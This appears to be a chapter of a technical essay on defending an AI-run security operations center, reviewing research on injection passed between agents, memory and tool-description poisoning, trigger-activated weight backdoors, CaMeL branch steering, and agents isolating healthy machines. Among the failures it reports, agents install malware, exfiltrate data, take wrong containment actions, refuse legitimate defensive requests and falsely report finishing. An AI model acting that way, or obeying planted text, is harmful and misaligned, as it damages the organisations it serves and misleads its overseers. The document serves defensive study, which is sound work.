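*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, AAAI 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Once the agents had started an ordinary task, one received a message with instructions that would destroy equipment. The study repeated this 36 times for each defence on each of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Misled agents usually passed the instructions on in their own words, so a filter that looked for the original text would have missed most copies.

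Peigné and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions to each agent's prompt. The other, which they call a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Both had a passive version, in which the agent only refused malicious messages, and an active version, in which it also tried to stop them from spreading. To measure cooperation, the researchers counted how often agents followed unusual but harmless requests.

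| Defence | Attack failed | Harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, either set of instructions stopped every attack, but cooperation fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive version and 16.7% with the active one. This would be a serious problem in a SOC, because incidents often call for unusual requests, such as disconnecting a server during the working day. The vaccines barely reduced cooperation, so the tradeoff is not inevitable, but they were less consistent. GPT-4o mini resisted only half of the attacks with or without the passive vaccine.

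Agents may also be more likely to follow a malicious request from another agent than one hidden in a document. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether agents built on 18 models could be made to install malware. Seventeen models did so at least once when the user asked, 15 when the request was hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent asked.

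The 100% figure counts a model as vulnerable if the attack worked even once in up to 18 trials. If the trials were independent, an attack with a 5% chance of working per trial would have a 60% chance of working at least once in 18 (1 − 0.95¹⁸). The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions, and its prompt contained little security advice. The experiment is strong evidence against giving an agent a terminal and telling it to do whatever another agent says, but it doesn't show how often a better-designed team would fail.

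More capable models may be harder to subvert in this way. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and prompted one to spread an idea through messages. The idea that AI should dominate humans took hold among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. The agents wrote these ideas into memory files, which lets an idea survive after an agent's context is wiped.

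Adding a brief warning about such ideas to each agent's prompt made the agents almost immune to them. Ideas also spread less when the first agent could message only one other agent. This is a reason to limit which agents can message each other, although Papadopoulos and colleagues had optimised the prompts for a team in which every agent could message every other.

This kind of warning would probably do little against the false migration story. Agents in a SOC are supposed to pass on findings, and a claim about a network address doesn't look like an ideology or an instruction.

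### Poisoned memory

Memory lets a false finding outlast the investigation that produced it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, describes the process with a simple formula. If τₜ is the record of what the agent read and did in session t, the memory after that session is

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where U is whatever method the system uses to update its memory. Before the next session, the agent retrieves the entries that seem relevant to its new task. One poisoned tool result in τₜ can therefore enter the memory and influence later sessions in which everything else the agent reads is genuine.

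*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reads a malicious document and stores the claim that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights to every database. When Alice later asks for data, the agent retrieves the claim and grants access she should not have. An agent that checked the company's access records at the time of the request would not make this mistake.

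Poisoned memory entries can have an effect out of proportion to their number. *SMSR* (2026) reports that in the MemoryGraft attack, ten poisoned entries in a store of 110 led to a poisoned-retrieval rate of 48%. Another attack, AgentPoison, succeeded end to end in 62.6% of attempts. Existing legitimate entries dilute the poison, so a newly installed agent may be at greater risk than one with a long history.

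*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier work on such attacks for assuming that the attacker can directly access the memory or the agent, or can store the same text hundreds of times. Those assumptions matter less in a SOC because its agents read attacker-controlled fields all day. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving memories aggressively helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

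A defence that learns from attacks can also learn the wrong lesson from a real one. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED, a system that reviews harmful episodes and writes security rules for the future. They hid an instruction in text the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent, a small Nemotron model, obeyed. SED correctly judged the episode harmful, but often wrote a rule against adding people to channels at all.

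Before this episode, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. Afterwards it completed 18, and about half in a second batch of runs. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and the original attack failed in all 60 later attempts. SED would have received a perfect score on a test that measured only resistance to attack. In a SOC, an attacker might use the same method to make the agents refuse a type of request that staff need during an incident.

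The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 did not. But even with no attacker, SED wrote overly broad rules when it mistook legitimate activity for an attack. Noor and Jiang reduced this problem by testing each new rule on eight invented legitimate requests and having it rewritten if it was too broad. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 were already narrow enough, nine became so after rewriting, and one stayed too broad.

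A sensible policy for the SOC's shared memory is to store each claim with its source and an expiry date, and to look up facts such as access rights and maintenance schedules each time they are needed. The investigator could still save a note about the migration, but would record in it that the only evidence was the name of a mailbox rule. A person should approve anything that permanently changes what the SOC detects or refuses.

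### Altered tool descriptions

An agent chooses tools by reading their descriptions. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Whoever writes a description can therefore put text in front of the model, often before it has looked at any evidence. For example, the description of a threat-intelligence lookup tool could include an instruction to send the tool any passwords found during the investigation, or to consult it before any other source.

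*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 agent frameworks. The attacks used tool descriptions, definitions of tool inputs, and the data that tools returned. They succeeded in 22.9% of tests, but most successes consisted of the agent calling the attacker's tool. Only 12.1% of the successes, or about 2.8% of all tests, ended with confirmed theft of a secret. None of the 12 frameworks had a defence designed for this attack.

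*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reviews research showing that the choice of model matters more than the choice of framework. It also cites MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers, in which more capable models were often easier to exploit, possibly because they follow detailed descriptions more faithfully. A SOC shouldn't assume that a more capable model will solve this problem, even though greater capability may have helped some models resist harmful ideas in the coding experiment.

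Tool descriptions are easier to protect than logs because the SOC can decide which ones to accept. Someone can review each description when the SOC installs the tool. Ordinary code can then store a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the text and disable the tool if the description changes. This catches a "rug pull", in which a supplier replaces a harmless description with a malicious one after the customer has approved it. It doesn't protect against false data from a tool whose description is unchanged.

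### Altered model weights

An attacker who can change the model itself doesn't need persuasive input to make it misbehave. Lazarus, a method Microsoft published in November 2026, plants a hidden command in a model by editing fewer than ten neurons. The model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input, then produces the command. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lazare, veni foras* that the method uses dormant neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer, which contribute almost nothing to ordinary output. It edits each one to push the model towards one token of the command, so the number of edited neurons roughly matches the command's length.

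Zeng and colleagues edited seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B using 23 examples. The edited model predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of those that didn't. With Qwen3.6-27B, success ranged from 51% with 23 examples to 83.7% with 2,393. The edits had little effect on ordinary tests. An edited Qwen model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original. The researchers measured predictions in recorded sessions and did not let triggered models act freely.

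The trigger can be an ordinary string in a tool's output. This works particularly well against a SOC because anyone who can attempt a sign-in and fail can put a string in its logs. The attacker must also alter the model before the SOC installs it, perhaps by publishing a modified copy of an open model or through access inside the company that supplies it.

Microsoft also tested whether AI agents could find the edits without an original model for comparison. The agents examined 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, and could label each one "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

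| Auditor | Edited: called tampered | Edited: called clean | Clean: called tampered | Clean: called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 47 | 2 | 96 |

GPT-6 Astra never called a model clean, whether or not it had been edited. Opus 5.5 reached a verdict more often, but it wrongly called 47 edited models clean. A security operations center could reasonably reject a model that either auditor calls tampered, but it shouldn't treat a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 as proof of safety.

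A separate statistical detector looked for unusual weights in the last layer. It caught 32 of 35 edited models in its test set and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones. If one in 100 models that a SOC considers is tampered with, 91% of the models flagged by a detector with these error rates would be clean. It is still useful for deciding which models to examine further. But Zeng and colleagues trained and tested it on the same family of edits, so edits made with a different method might escape it.

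Detectors for other kinds of backdoor have also done well on the attacks their developers chose to test. AI News reported that an earlier Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, which researchers had trained to produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. None of these results covers every way of altering a model.

Checking where a model came from is easier. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a modified model with the original its supplier says it started from, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas these edits change a few weights a lot. They also recommend signed records of each model's history. A signature shows who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since, but an insider could alter the model before the company signs it.

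### Separating instructions from data

The unaltered models in these experiments fail partly because they read instructions and evidence together. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the evidence, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model reads the evidence and returns values to the program but can't call any tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, the interpreter running the program labels each value with its source and permitted readers. A security policy can check these labels before a tool runs.

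For a triage agent, the privileged model might write this program:

```
alert = get_alert(id)
answer = quarantined_model("Is this activity authorised?", alert)
if answer == "yes":
    close_alert(id)
else:
    send_to_analyst(id)
```

If the mailbox rule's name contains an instruction to delete logs, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes logs. But the name can still lead the quarantined model to classify the activity as authorised. The model then answers "yes" and the program closes the alert, as planned. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also notes that separating the two models doesn't stop an attacker from influencing the quarantined model's answers.

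The labels may not catch the problem either. The attacker influenced which branch ran, but the only value passed to `close_alert` is the alert's identifier, which comes from a trusted source. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that labels that track data but not branch choices are insufficient for some programs. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to track both. In triage, however, strict mode would label nearly every closure as dependent on untrusted evidence, because judging such evidence is the agent's job. The SOC would still have to decide what evidence is good enough, for example by requiring a matching change record before the program can close an alert.

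CaMeL also needs changes before it can protect a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built three CaMeL agents using GPT-5.2, one to coordinate, one to search a database and one to send notifications. An instruction planted in the database didn't affect the first two. But the coordinator copied the database's contents into its message to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the message as a trusted request. The agent then emailed private data to an outsider. Each agent was secure on its own, but the handoff turned data into an instruction, much as the migration story became more trusted with each handoff.

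Multi-CaMeL splits each message into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model can read, and data, which it can't. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool's output out of the instructions. In tests with five models, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks even without CaMeL, so the benchmark may be too easy for the strongest models.

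On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models tested, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. CaMeL lowers task completion mainly because it has to plan before seeing the data. It therefore probably suits response, where the possible actions are known in advance, better than investigations in which each search depends on the previous result.

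### When a second opinion helps

If separating instructions from data can't prevent a wrong verdict, another option is to ask several agents. Suppose an attack has a 0.2 chance of fooling any one agent, and three agents vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that it fools at least two is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If the agents share a weakness, either all of them are fooled or none are, and the chance stays at 0.2. The voting rule also matters.

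| How many fooled agents the attacker needs | Independent errors | Same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 0.488 | 0.2 |
| At least two of three | 0.104 | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.008 | 0.2 |

It is hardest for an attacker to get the SOC to close an alert when all three agents must agree to close it, but this rule also gives analysts more false alarms. If any one agent can order containment, adding agents gives an attacker more chances to get a harmless server disconnected.

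Real agents will usually fall between the two columns. If half of all attacks exploit a shared weakness and the rest affect each agent independently, an attack fools a majority with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.104 = 0.152. Running the same model three times may help even less, since flash-lite gave the same verdicts when Canale reran it.

Using different models helps only if they fail on different attacks. The false product story in malware often fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro but never got a "benign" verdict from GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7, which suggests that diversity can be valuable. But Lupinacci and colleagues used the same set of prompts on every model and succeeded against most of them. A SOC can't assume that models from different suppliers fail independently, so it should run the same attacks against each model it plans to use and count how often the models fail on the same attack.

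The agents also need separate evidence. Three different models that all read the triage agent's summary may accept the same false claim about a migration. In the mailbox case, one agent could read the full alert, another could see only server-recorded times and addresses, and a third could look for the migration in the company's change records. Each should reach a verdict before seeing the others'. If the change records list no migration, the third agent can object on that basis, even if it is no better than the others at judging the rule's name.

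Permissions limit the harm when all the agents are wrong. The investigator needs to search logs but not change detection rules, and the agent that reads attacker-controlled fields should not be able to act on them. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested role-based permissions and three other defences on a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all since replaced. For each kind of attack, they reported the highest success rate among the three models.

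| Defence | Attacks through tool results | Attacks through agents' messages | Attacks on coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions only | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on everything entering or leaving an agent | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool permissions by role | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual messages | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
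| All four | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence worked well against every route. Permissions did nothing to stop malicious messages, but they prevented every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. The attacks came from a fixed set of 50 texts for each method, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better against all the defences combined.

The large effect of signing is a little surprising, because a misled agent can sign a false message as easily as a true one. For a SOC, the record of origin that accompanies the signature is probably more useful. In the mailbox case, the triage agent's message could carry the following record:

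| Part of the message | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The address belongs to a mail migration |
| Source | Name of a mailbox rule |
| Who controls the source | Anyone with access to the mailbox |
| Independent confirmation | None |
| Expires | When this investigation ends |

Ordinary code should attach the source to the message and copy it into every summary and memory entry, because a model might omit the source when rewriting the message. The code that controls detection rules could then reject a request to add the address to the exceptions, even if all three agents accept the message as true.

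## Deciding which containment actions an agent may take alone

Ordinary code can reject an agent's request, but someone has to decide beforehand which requests it should accept. This is especially hard for containment. An intruder can spread to more machines if the agent delays, but an agent that acts on weak evidence can cut off a machine the organisation needs, which may be what the attacker wants.

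### Provoking a defender into harming its owner

This weakness is older than language-model agents. The program DenyHosts reads a server's sign-in log and blocks addresses that seem to be guessing passwords. According to *CVE-2007-4323* in the US National Vulnerability Database, version 2.6 misread some log lines. An attacker could get any address blocked, including a customer's or the server administrator's, by putting it in the text of a sign-in attempt.

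The security company SafeBreach found a more destructive case, in which text that anyone can submit through a website's registration form might reach the site's database and lead Microsoft Defender to delete the whole database. TechRadar's *Windows Defender could be tricked into deleting databases* explains that Defender and a Kaspersky product look for byte sequences typical of malware, so they can flag harmless data that contains one. Microsoft partly acknowledged the findings but decided not to pursue them further.

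A language model can consider context, so a single stray string may be less likely to fool it. But it also responds to plausible stories, which gives an attacker more ways to provoke it. Suppose the attacker in the mailbox intrusion wants payroll offline on payday. The attacker can't sign in to the payroll server, but can use the stolen account to report emails claiming that the server is spreading malware, and can send suspicious-looking traffic to it. If the agent isolates the server, the company's own agent has caused the outage. The attacker could demand money to stop, or break in elsewhere while the SOC is busy. Repeated false isolations might also persuade the SOC to switch off automatic containment, which would help the attacker later.

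Automatic responses can cause outages even when nobody deliberately triggers them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that a badly configured response platform may mistake normal behaviour for an incident, isolate the system and disrupt services. It advises against such platforms for organisations that lack an established SIEM or an experienced security team.

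### How often models contain the wrong thing

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measures this kind of mistake in a simulator, using four models that each faced 40 incidents. Every incident starts with a phishing email. The attacker, a language model restricted to a fixed sequence of stages, then uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches data and tries to send it out. The defending model has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains, reset accounts and submit a report. Some of the evidence contains planted text. Barnes scores containment only on the actions the model takes, so a recommendation in the report earns no credit.

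| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Containment rate | Share of episodes with at least one containment action |
| False-positive rate | Share of episodes with at least one wrong containment action |
| Evidence-gated action rate | Share of containment actions taken after the model had retrieved trusted evidence about the target |
| Blast radius | Wrong containment actions divided by correct ones |
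| Injection violation rate | Share of episodes in which a tool call contained text found only in planted material |

In January 2026, the four models took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of episodes. Planted text written to fit the incident, such as a fake security advisory, led to injection violations in 15% to 25% of episodes, compared with at most 7.5% for crude commands to ignore previous instructions. A violation shows that the model used the attacker's text in an action, but not why.

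Barnes's *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) adds four more models, tested by February. The table gives counts out of 40 episodes.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong action | Evidence retrieved first | Violations from text that fits the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 37.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 39.2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 42.9% | 15% |
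| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 26 | 54.2% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 72.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 62.6% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 35.2% | 15% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 26.7% | 25% |

GPT-5.2's false-positive rate of 82.5% means that 33 of its 40 episodes included at least one wrong action, alongside correct ones. Its blast radius was 0.43, which suggests that roughly 30% of its containment actions were wrong. Every episode contained a real attack, although Barnes describes the models as acting in episodes they should have left alone. OpenSec therefore tests whether a model picks the right targets during an incident, but does not measure how often it would act when there is no attack.

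Sonnet 4.5 looks the most restrained of the original four models, partly because it took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes. The attacker reached the final stage, sending data out, in all 15. Sonnet 4.5 made a wrong move in 18 of the 25 episodes where it did act (72%), or 45% of all 40. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few episodes, and the 95% confidence interval for the 45% rate runs from about 31% to 60%.

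Sonnet 4.6 retrieved evidence before acting more often than any other model and waited until step 9.8 on average to act, yet it took a wrong action in 37 episodes. Looking up a machine before isolating it evidently doesn't ensure that the model draws the right conclusion. The test settings may have contributed to the errors. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (Barnes, 2026), Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 ran without extended reasoning, and responses were limited to 600 tokens. But Kimi K2.5, which did reason before answering, still took a wrong action in 18 of the 21 episodes where it acted.

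A single overall score can hide these mistakes. Barnes awards a point for each correct containment, deducts half a point for each wrong one up to a cap, and deducts nothing for a missed attack. Of the original four models, DeepSeek V3.2 scored highest and Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, even though Sonnet 4.5 took the fewest wrong actions. *StateFence* (2026), which also evaluates defensive agents, scores more strictly and fails a case if the agent takes any unsafe action, even if it also takes a correct one. Under a similar rule, Opus 4.6 would have passed at most one of its 40 episodes.

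In July 2026, *SecRespond* gave 23 models disk snapshots from ten compromised cloud machines and asked for an investigation and a repair plan. The models reliably found problems that alerts pointed to, but none found and fixed everything on any machine. This test measures thoroughness, and a thorough agent might still isolate the wrong server. Canale's November simulation measured mistaken actions. When the model needed 80% confidence to act, it took 16 automatic actions a day, two of which hit harmless activity. Raising the threshold to 95% reduced this only to 1.3 of 14. One mistaken action isolated an engineer who was handling an incident.

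OpenSec tested models that their makers have since replaced. Barnes has published the simulator and its scenarios, so a SOC can run the same test on the model it plans to use.

### When acting is worth the risk

Some wrong actions are acceptable if the alternative is a serious breach. Let p be the probability that a machine is under attack, C the cost of containing it if it is healthy, and L the loss if the SOC leaves a real attack uncontained. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Acting is cheaper when

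p > C / (C + L)

Suppose wrongly isolating the payroll server costs $20,000 and an uncontained attack on it costs $180,000. The threshold is 20/(20 + 180), or 10%. At p = 0.3, isolating the server has an expected cost of $14,000 and doing nothing has an expected cost of $54,000, so the agent should isolate it. At p = 0.05, the expected costs are $19,000 and $9,000, so the agent should not isolate it.

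Even a well-judged policy would isolate many healthy machines at this threshold. If every isolation happened when the probability of compromise was just above 10%, almost nine in ten would be mistakes. The models' wrong actions in OpenSec are harder to justify because the models often hadn't retrieved any trusted evidence about the target, which might have taken only one more step.

The rule works only if p is accurate, and a model's stated confidence may not be. Canale measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The two commercial models' stated confidence scored 0.25 and 0.18, while the best software for combining signals scored 0.10. A SOC should check any source of p against past cases before connecting it to a containment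 tool.

Waiting also usually leaves the option of acting later. If a person will review the case soon, the agent only needs to consider D, the damage the attack would do before the review. The threshold for acting alone becomes C/(C + D), assuming that the person then makes the right decision. If an attack on payroll would cause 30 of its 180 in damage before the review, the threshold rises from 10% to 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. Faster attacks do more damage before the review, which lowers the threshold and strengthens the case for letting the agent act alone.

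### When the attacker can change the estimate

Suppose the payroll server has a 0.2% chance of being under attack on any given day. An unusual traffic pattern appears on 80% of days with an attack and 1% of days without one. When the pattern appears, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack as

(0.002 × 0.8) / (0.002 × 0.8 + 0.998 × 0.01) ≈ 14%

This is above the original 10% threshold, so the agent isolates the server. Suppose an attacker then learns to imitate the pattern without breaking in, and does so often enough that the pattern appears on 4% of days when the server is healthy. The same calculation now gives a result of about 4%, which is below the threshold, so the agent should leave the server running. An agent that still uses the old 1% figure will isolate a healthy server every time the attacker imitates the pattern.

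A high potential loss lowers the threshold, so the attacker needs less false evidence to push p above it. Cover stories can also lower p and stop the agent from containing a real attack. A SOC will rarely know how often attackers fake a particular signal, so it is safer to let an agent act alone only when evidence outside the attacker's control supports the action. For the payroll server, that evidence might be a record of which programs ran on it rather than strange traffic, which anyone can send.

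The rule also evaluates each decision separately. If an attacker provokes ten isolations at a cost of 20 each, the total is 200, more than the 180 from one uncontained attack. Ordinary code can limit this total by counting the agent's actions. A limit of three automatic isolations a day would cap the cost of these provoked isolations at 60 before a person has to step in. But an attacker could use up the limit on decoys before starting the real attack, so the system should call in an analyst as soon as the limit is reached. Critical servers should also have a separate limit from laptops.

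### A boundary between the model and the firewall

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, May 2026, revised September) reports on building and testing a system that separates a model's conclusions from the power to act on them. Each agent consists of three files. A manifest lists the actions the agent may request, the fields its report must contain and how many searches it may run. A prompt explains how to investigate, and a context file describes the local network, including legitimate services that might look suspicious.

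When a sensor raises an alert, the software chooses an agent and gives it read-only access to a limited set of logs. The agent investigates and files a structured report. Ordinary code is then supposed to make three checks:

- The report has the right form, with every required field present and of the right type.
- The manifest allows the requested action.
- The target appears in the evidence the agent retrieved.

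Only a report that passes can lead to a change on the network. While the system was running in the experiments, the code checked each report's form and whether its actions were permitted. Barbieri and colleagues checked the targets only after the runs, using the recorded search results. To check targets live, the software would need to recognise when different records refer to the same machine or person.

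Barbieri and colleagues tested two agents on a simulated ransomware-style attack against a small company network. One looked for infected machines contacting the attacker's server, and the other for stolen data leaving the network. Both could request only one action, blocking a network connection. Each agent ran three times with each of three models.

| Model | Attack contained | Malformed report | Decided not to act |
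|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 of 6 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 6 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **13 of 18** | **4** | **1** |

In the 13 successful trials, the attacker infected one machine and stole no files. The block took effect 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt, not counting the time needed to raise the alert. In each of the five failed trials, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

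Every block hit the attacker's server. In one trial, an infected machine was connecting to the attacker's program and to a legitimate monitoring service at the same address but on different ports. GPT-5.2 blocked only the malicious port, whereas blocking the whole address would also have cut off the monitoring.

Every trial contained a real attack, so the agents' perfect record on targets is little evidence of how often they would block harmless traffic on an ordinary day. Barbieri and colleagues did not test injection or tampered logs. They also did not run the same models without the structured report, so the experiment can't show that the boundary improved the models' decisions. It does show that a SOC can limit what a model can change and record why each attempt failed.

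### What the checks cannot stop

Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that the payroll server is infected and asks to isolate it. Payroll goes offline because the request passes all three checks: the report is correctly formatted, isolation is on the list of permitted actions, and the server's name appears in the logs.

An attacker can arrange this by getting the target's name into the evidence. DenyHosts would have passed the same checks, because it was built to block addresses and the victim's address was in the log. The check on targets stops a model from inventing a machine, but it doesn't show whether a name in a log belongs to an attacker, a victim or a bystander.

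Models can also pick the wrong target on their own. In OpenSec, GPT-5.2 repeatedly isolated the machine it seemed to expect the attacker to move to next, and blocked legitimate billing and human-resources domains. Barnes suggests the model relied on general assumptions about attackers instead of evidence from the incident. If so, an attacker who learned those assumptions could predict what the agent would shut down.

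Code can make some of these errors less likely by requiring stronger evidence for each type of action. For example, it could let an agent block an outside address only if the company's own firewall recorded a connection with that address, and isolate a machine only if there is a record of a malicious program running there. It could also check the target against an inventory and require approval before isolating payroll, the sign-in system or the SOC's own tools. PocketAgents does not yet support such exceptions, blocks that expire, or blocks that need approval from several people.

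Even with these additions, the agent could misinterpret genuine records. It could mistake a backup for data theft, or an administrator's repair script for an intruder. Limits on the action itself have to contain the damage from such mistakes.

### Matching authority to the action

Shahriar and colleagues' levels, described earlier, assign one degree of authority to a whole agent or workflow. For containment, it makes more sense to set authority separately for each action. An agent could then isolate laptops on its own but only recommend isolating servers.

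The threshold rule helps decide which containment actions an agent may take alone. The table below is based on invented costs and the assumption that each action would prevent 30 units of damage while the SOC waits for a person.

| Action | Cost if wrong | Threshold for acting alone | Suggested authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address for 30 minutes | 0.5 | 2% | Automatic |
| Isolate a laptop until someone reviews it | 2 | 6% | Automatic, with a daily limit |
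| Isolate the payroll server for 30 minutes | 5 | 14% | Automatic only with evidence the attacker can't write |
| Isolate the payroll server until someone restores it | 20 | 40% | Human approval |
| Wipe the payroll server | 200 | 87% | Human approval, after copying the disk |

Fully automatic action is fastest and suits narrow measures that cause little disruption. It still needs a limit on the number of actions, since wrongly isolating 500 laptops, at 2 units of disruption each, would be far worse than one payroll outage.

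A time limit on a block reduces the harm from a mistake because the service comes back even if nobody notices the error. Ordinary code should enforce the limit so that expiry doesn't depend on the model. But an intruder can wait for a block to end, so an analyst should review the case before it does. Renewing the block should require new evidence, because otherwise an attacker could keep payroll offline all day by provoking one short block after another.

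Reversible actions are safer than permanent ones, though undoing an action may not undo its effects. For example, reconnecting the payroll server doesn't undo a delay in paying that morning's salaries. Choosing the most reversible version of an action, such as quarantining a suspicious file instead of deleting it, also helps. Quarantine would still have taken the database in SafeBreach's example offline, but its owner could have restored it.

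A system designed only for speed may ignore these distinctions. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) built an agent that simulates the consequences of several responses and chooses the one with the shortest expected recovery time. In tests on published incident logs, it recovered up to 23% faster than leading general-purpose models. One example response to ransomware disconnects the infected server, copies its disk for investigators, and then wipes the server. This order is sensible if the server is infected, but the agent's objective includes only time, with no separate penalty for disconnecting or wiping a healthy machine. A SOC could let such a planner carry out the disconnection and leave the wipe to a person.

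Government advice also supports human approval of the most consequential actions. ASD (2026) recommends clear approval points for higher-risk activities by agents in cyber defence. CyberScoop reports that joint guidance from several governments calls for a person to sign off high-impact actions. For a payroll server, the approver should see the underlying records as well as the agent's summary, and should know who depends on the server and what will happen if they do nothing for an hour. However, a fast attacker can use the time that approval takes.

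A SOC can give an agent more authority as evidence about its judgement accumulates. According to GovTechReview's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, ASD advises increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. A SOC might at first let the agent only propose actions, then automate those that analysts almost always approve. It should reconsider those permissions when it replaces the model, since Sonnet 4.6 took wrong actions in about twice as many OpenSec episodes as Sonnet 4.5.

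### When the agent returns nothing usable

Rejecting a malformed report prevents a garbled command from changing the network, but it doesn't stop the attack. In all four PocketAgents trials with malformed reports, the code rejected the report and the attack ran to completion.

Three of these failures came from GPT-4o mini, which described its findings in prose and never produced a structured report. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight structured reports during the investigation but did not include one in its final answer. Using the last of the eight might have stopped the attack, but Barbieri and colleagues chose not to allow this because the agent might have found later evidence that changed its conclusion. A better response would be to ask the model once more for a final report and to involve an analyst if that fails.

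Refusals can leave the same gap. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models refused 43.8% of legitimate requests about strengthening a system's defences and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may stop or even report that it has finished. Telling the model that it has authorisation may make refusals more likely, so rather than rely on that, a SOC should check that the action took effect, for instance by querying the firewall for the block.

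Sometimes a defensive agent fails because its model never runs. Barbieri and colleagues planned 36 trials with six models, but the providers rejected every request to three of them. Two of the model names no longer worked, and the third model didn't accept one of the settings. They reasonably left these 18 trials out of their results, since the trials gave no evidence about the agents' judgement. In a SOC, though, a provider retiring a model could disable the defence without any attack.

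The response should depend on what went wrong:

| Outcome | What the surrounding software should do |
|---|---|
| Malformed report or refusal | Try once more, then use another model or a fixed playbook, and notify an analyst |
| Provider unavailable | Switch immediately to the playbook and notify an analyst |
| Time or search limit reached | Keep the case open and pass the evidence found so far to an analyst |
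| Forbidden action, or target missing from the evidence | Reject the request and have an analyst check for manipulation |
| Valid decision not to act | Leave the alert subject to the usual rules for closing it |

A decision not to act should have its own category because it may be correct, but it can also do as much harm as a crash. In the one PocketAgents trial where GPT-4o mini decided not to act, the attacker infected the same seven machines and stole the same four files as in the trials with malformed reports. An analyst should therefore review the decision if a severe alert remains unexplained.

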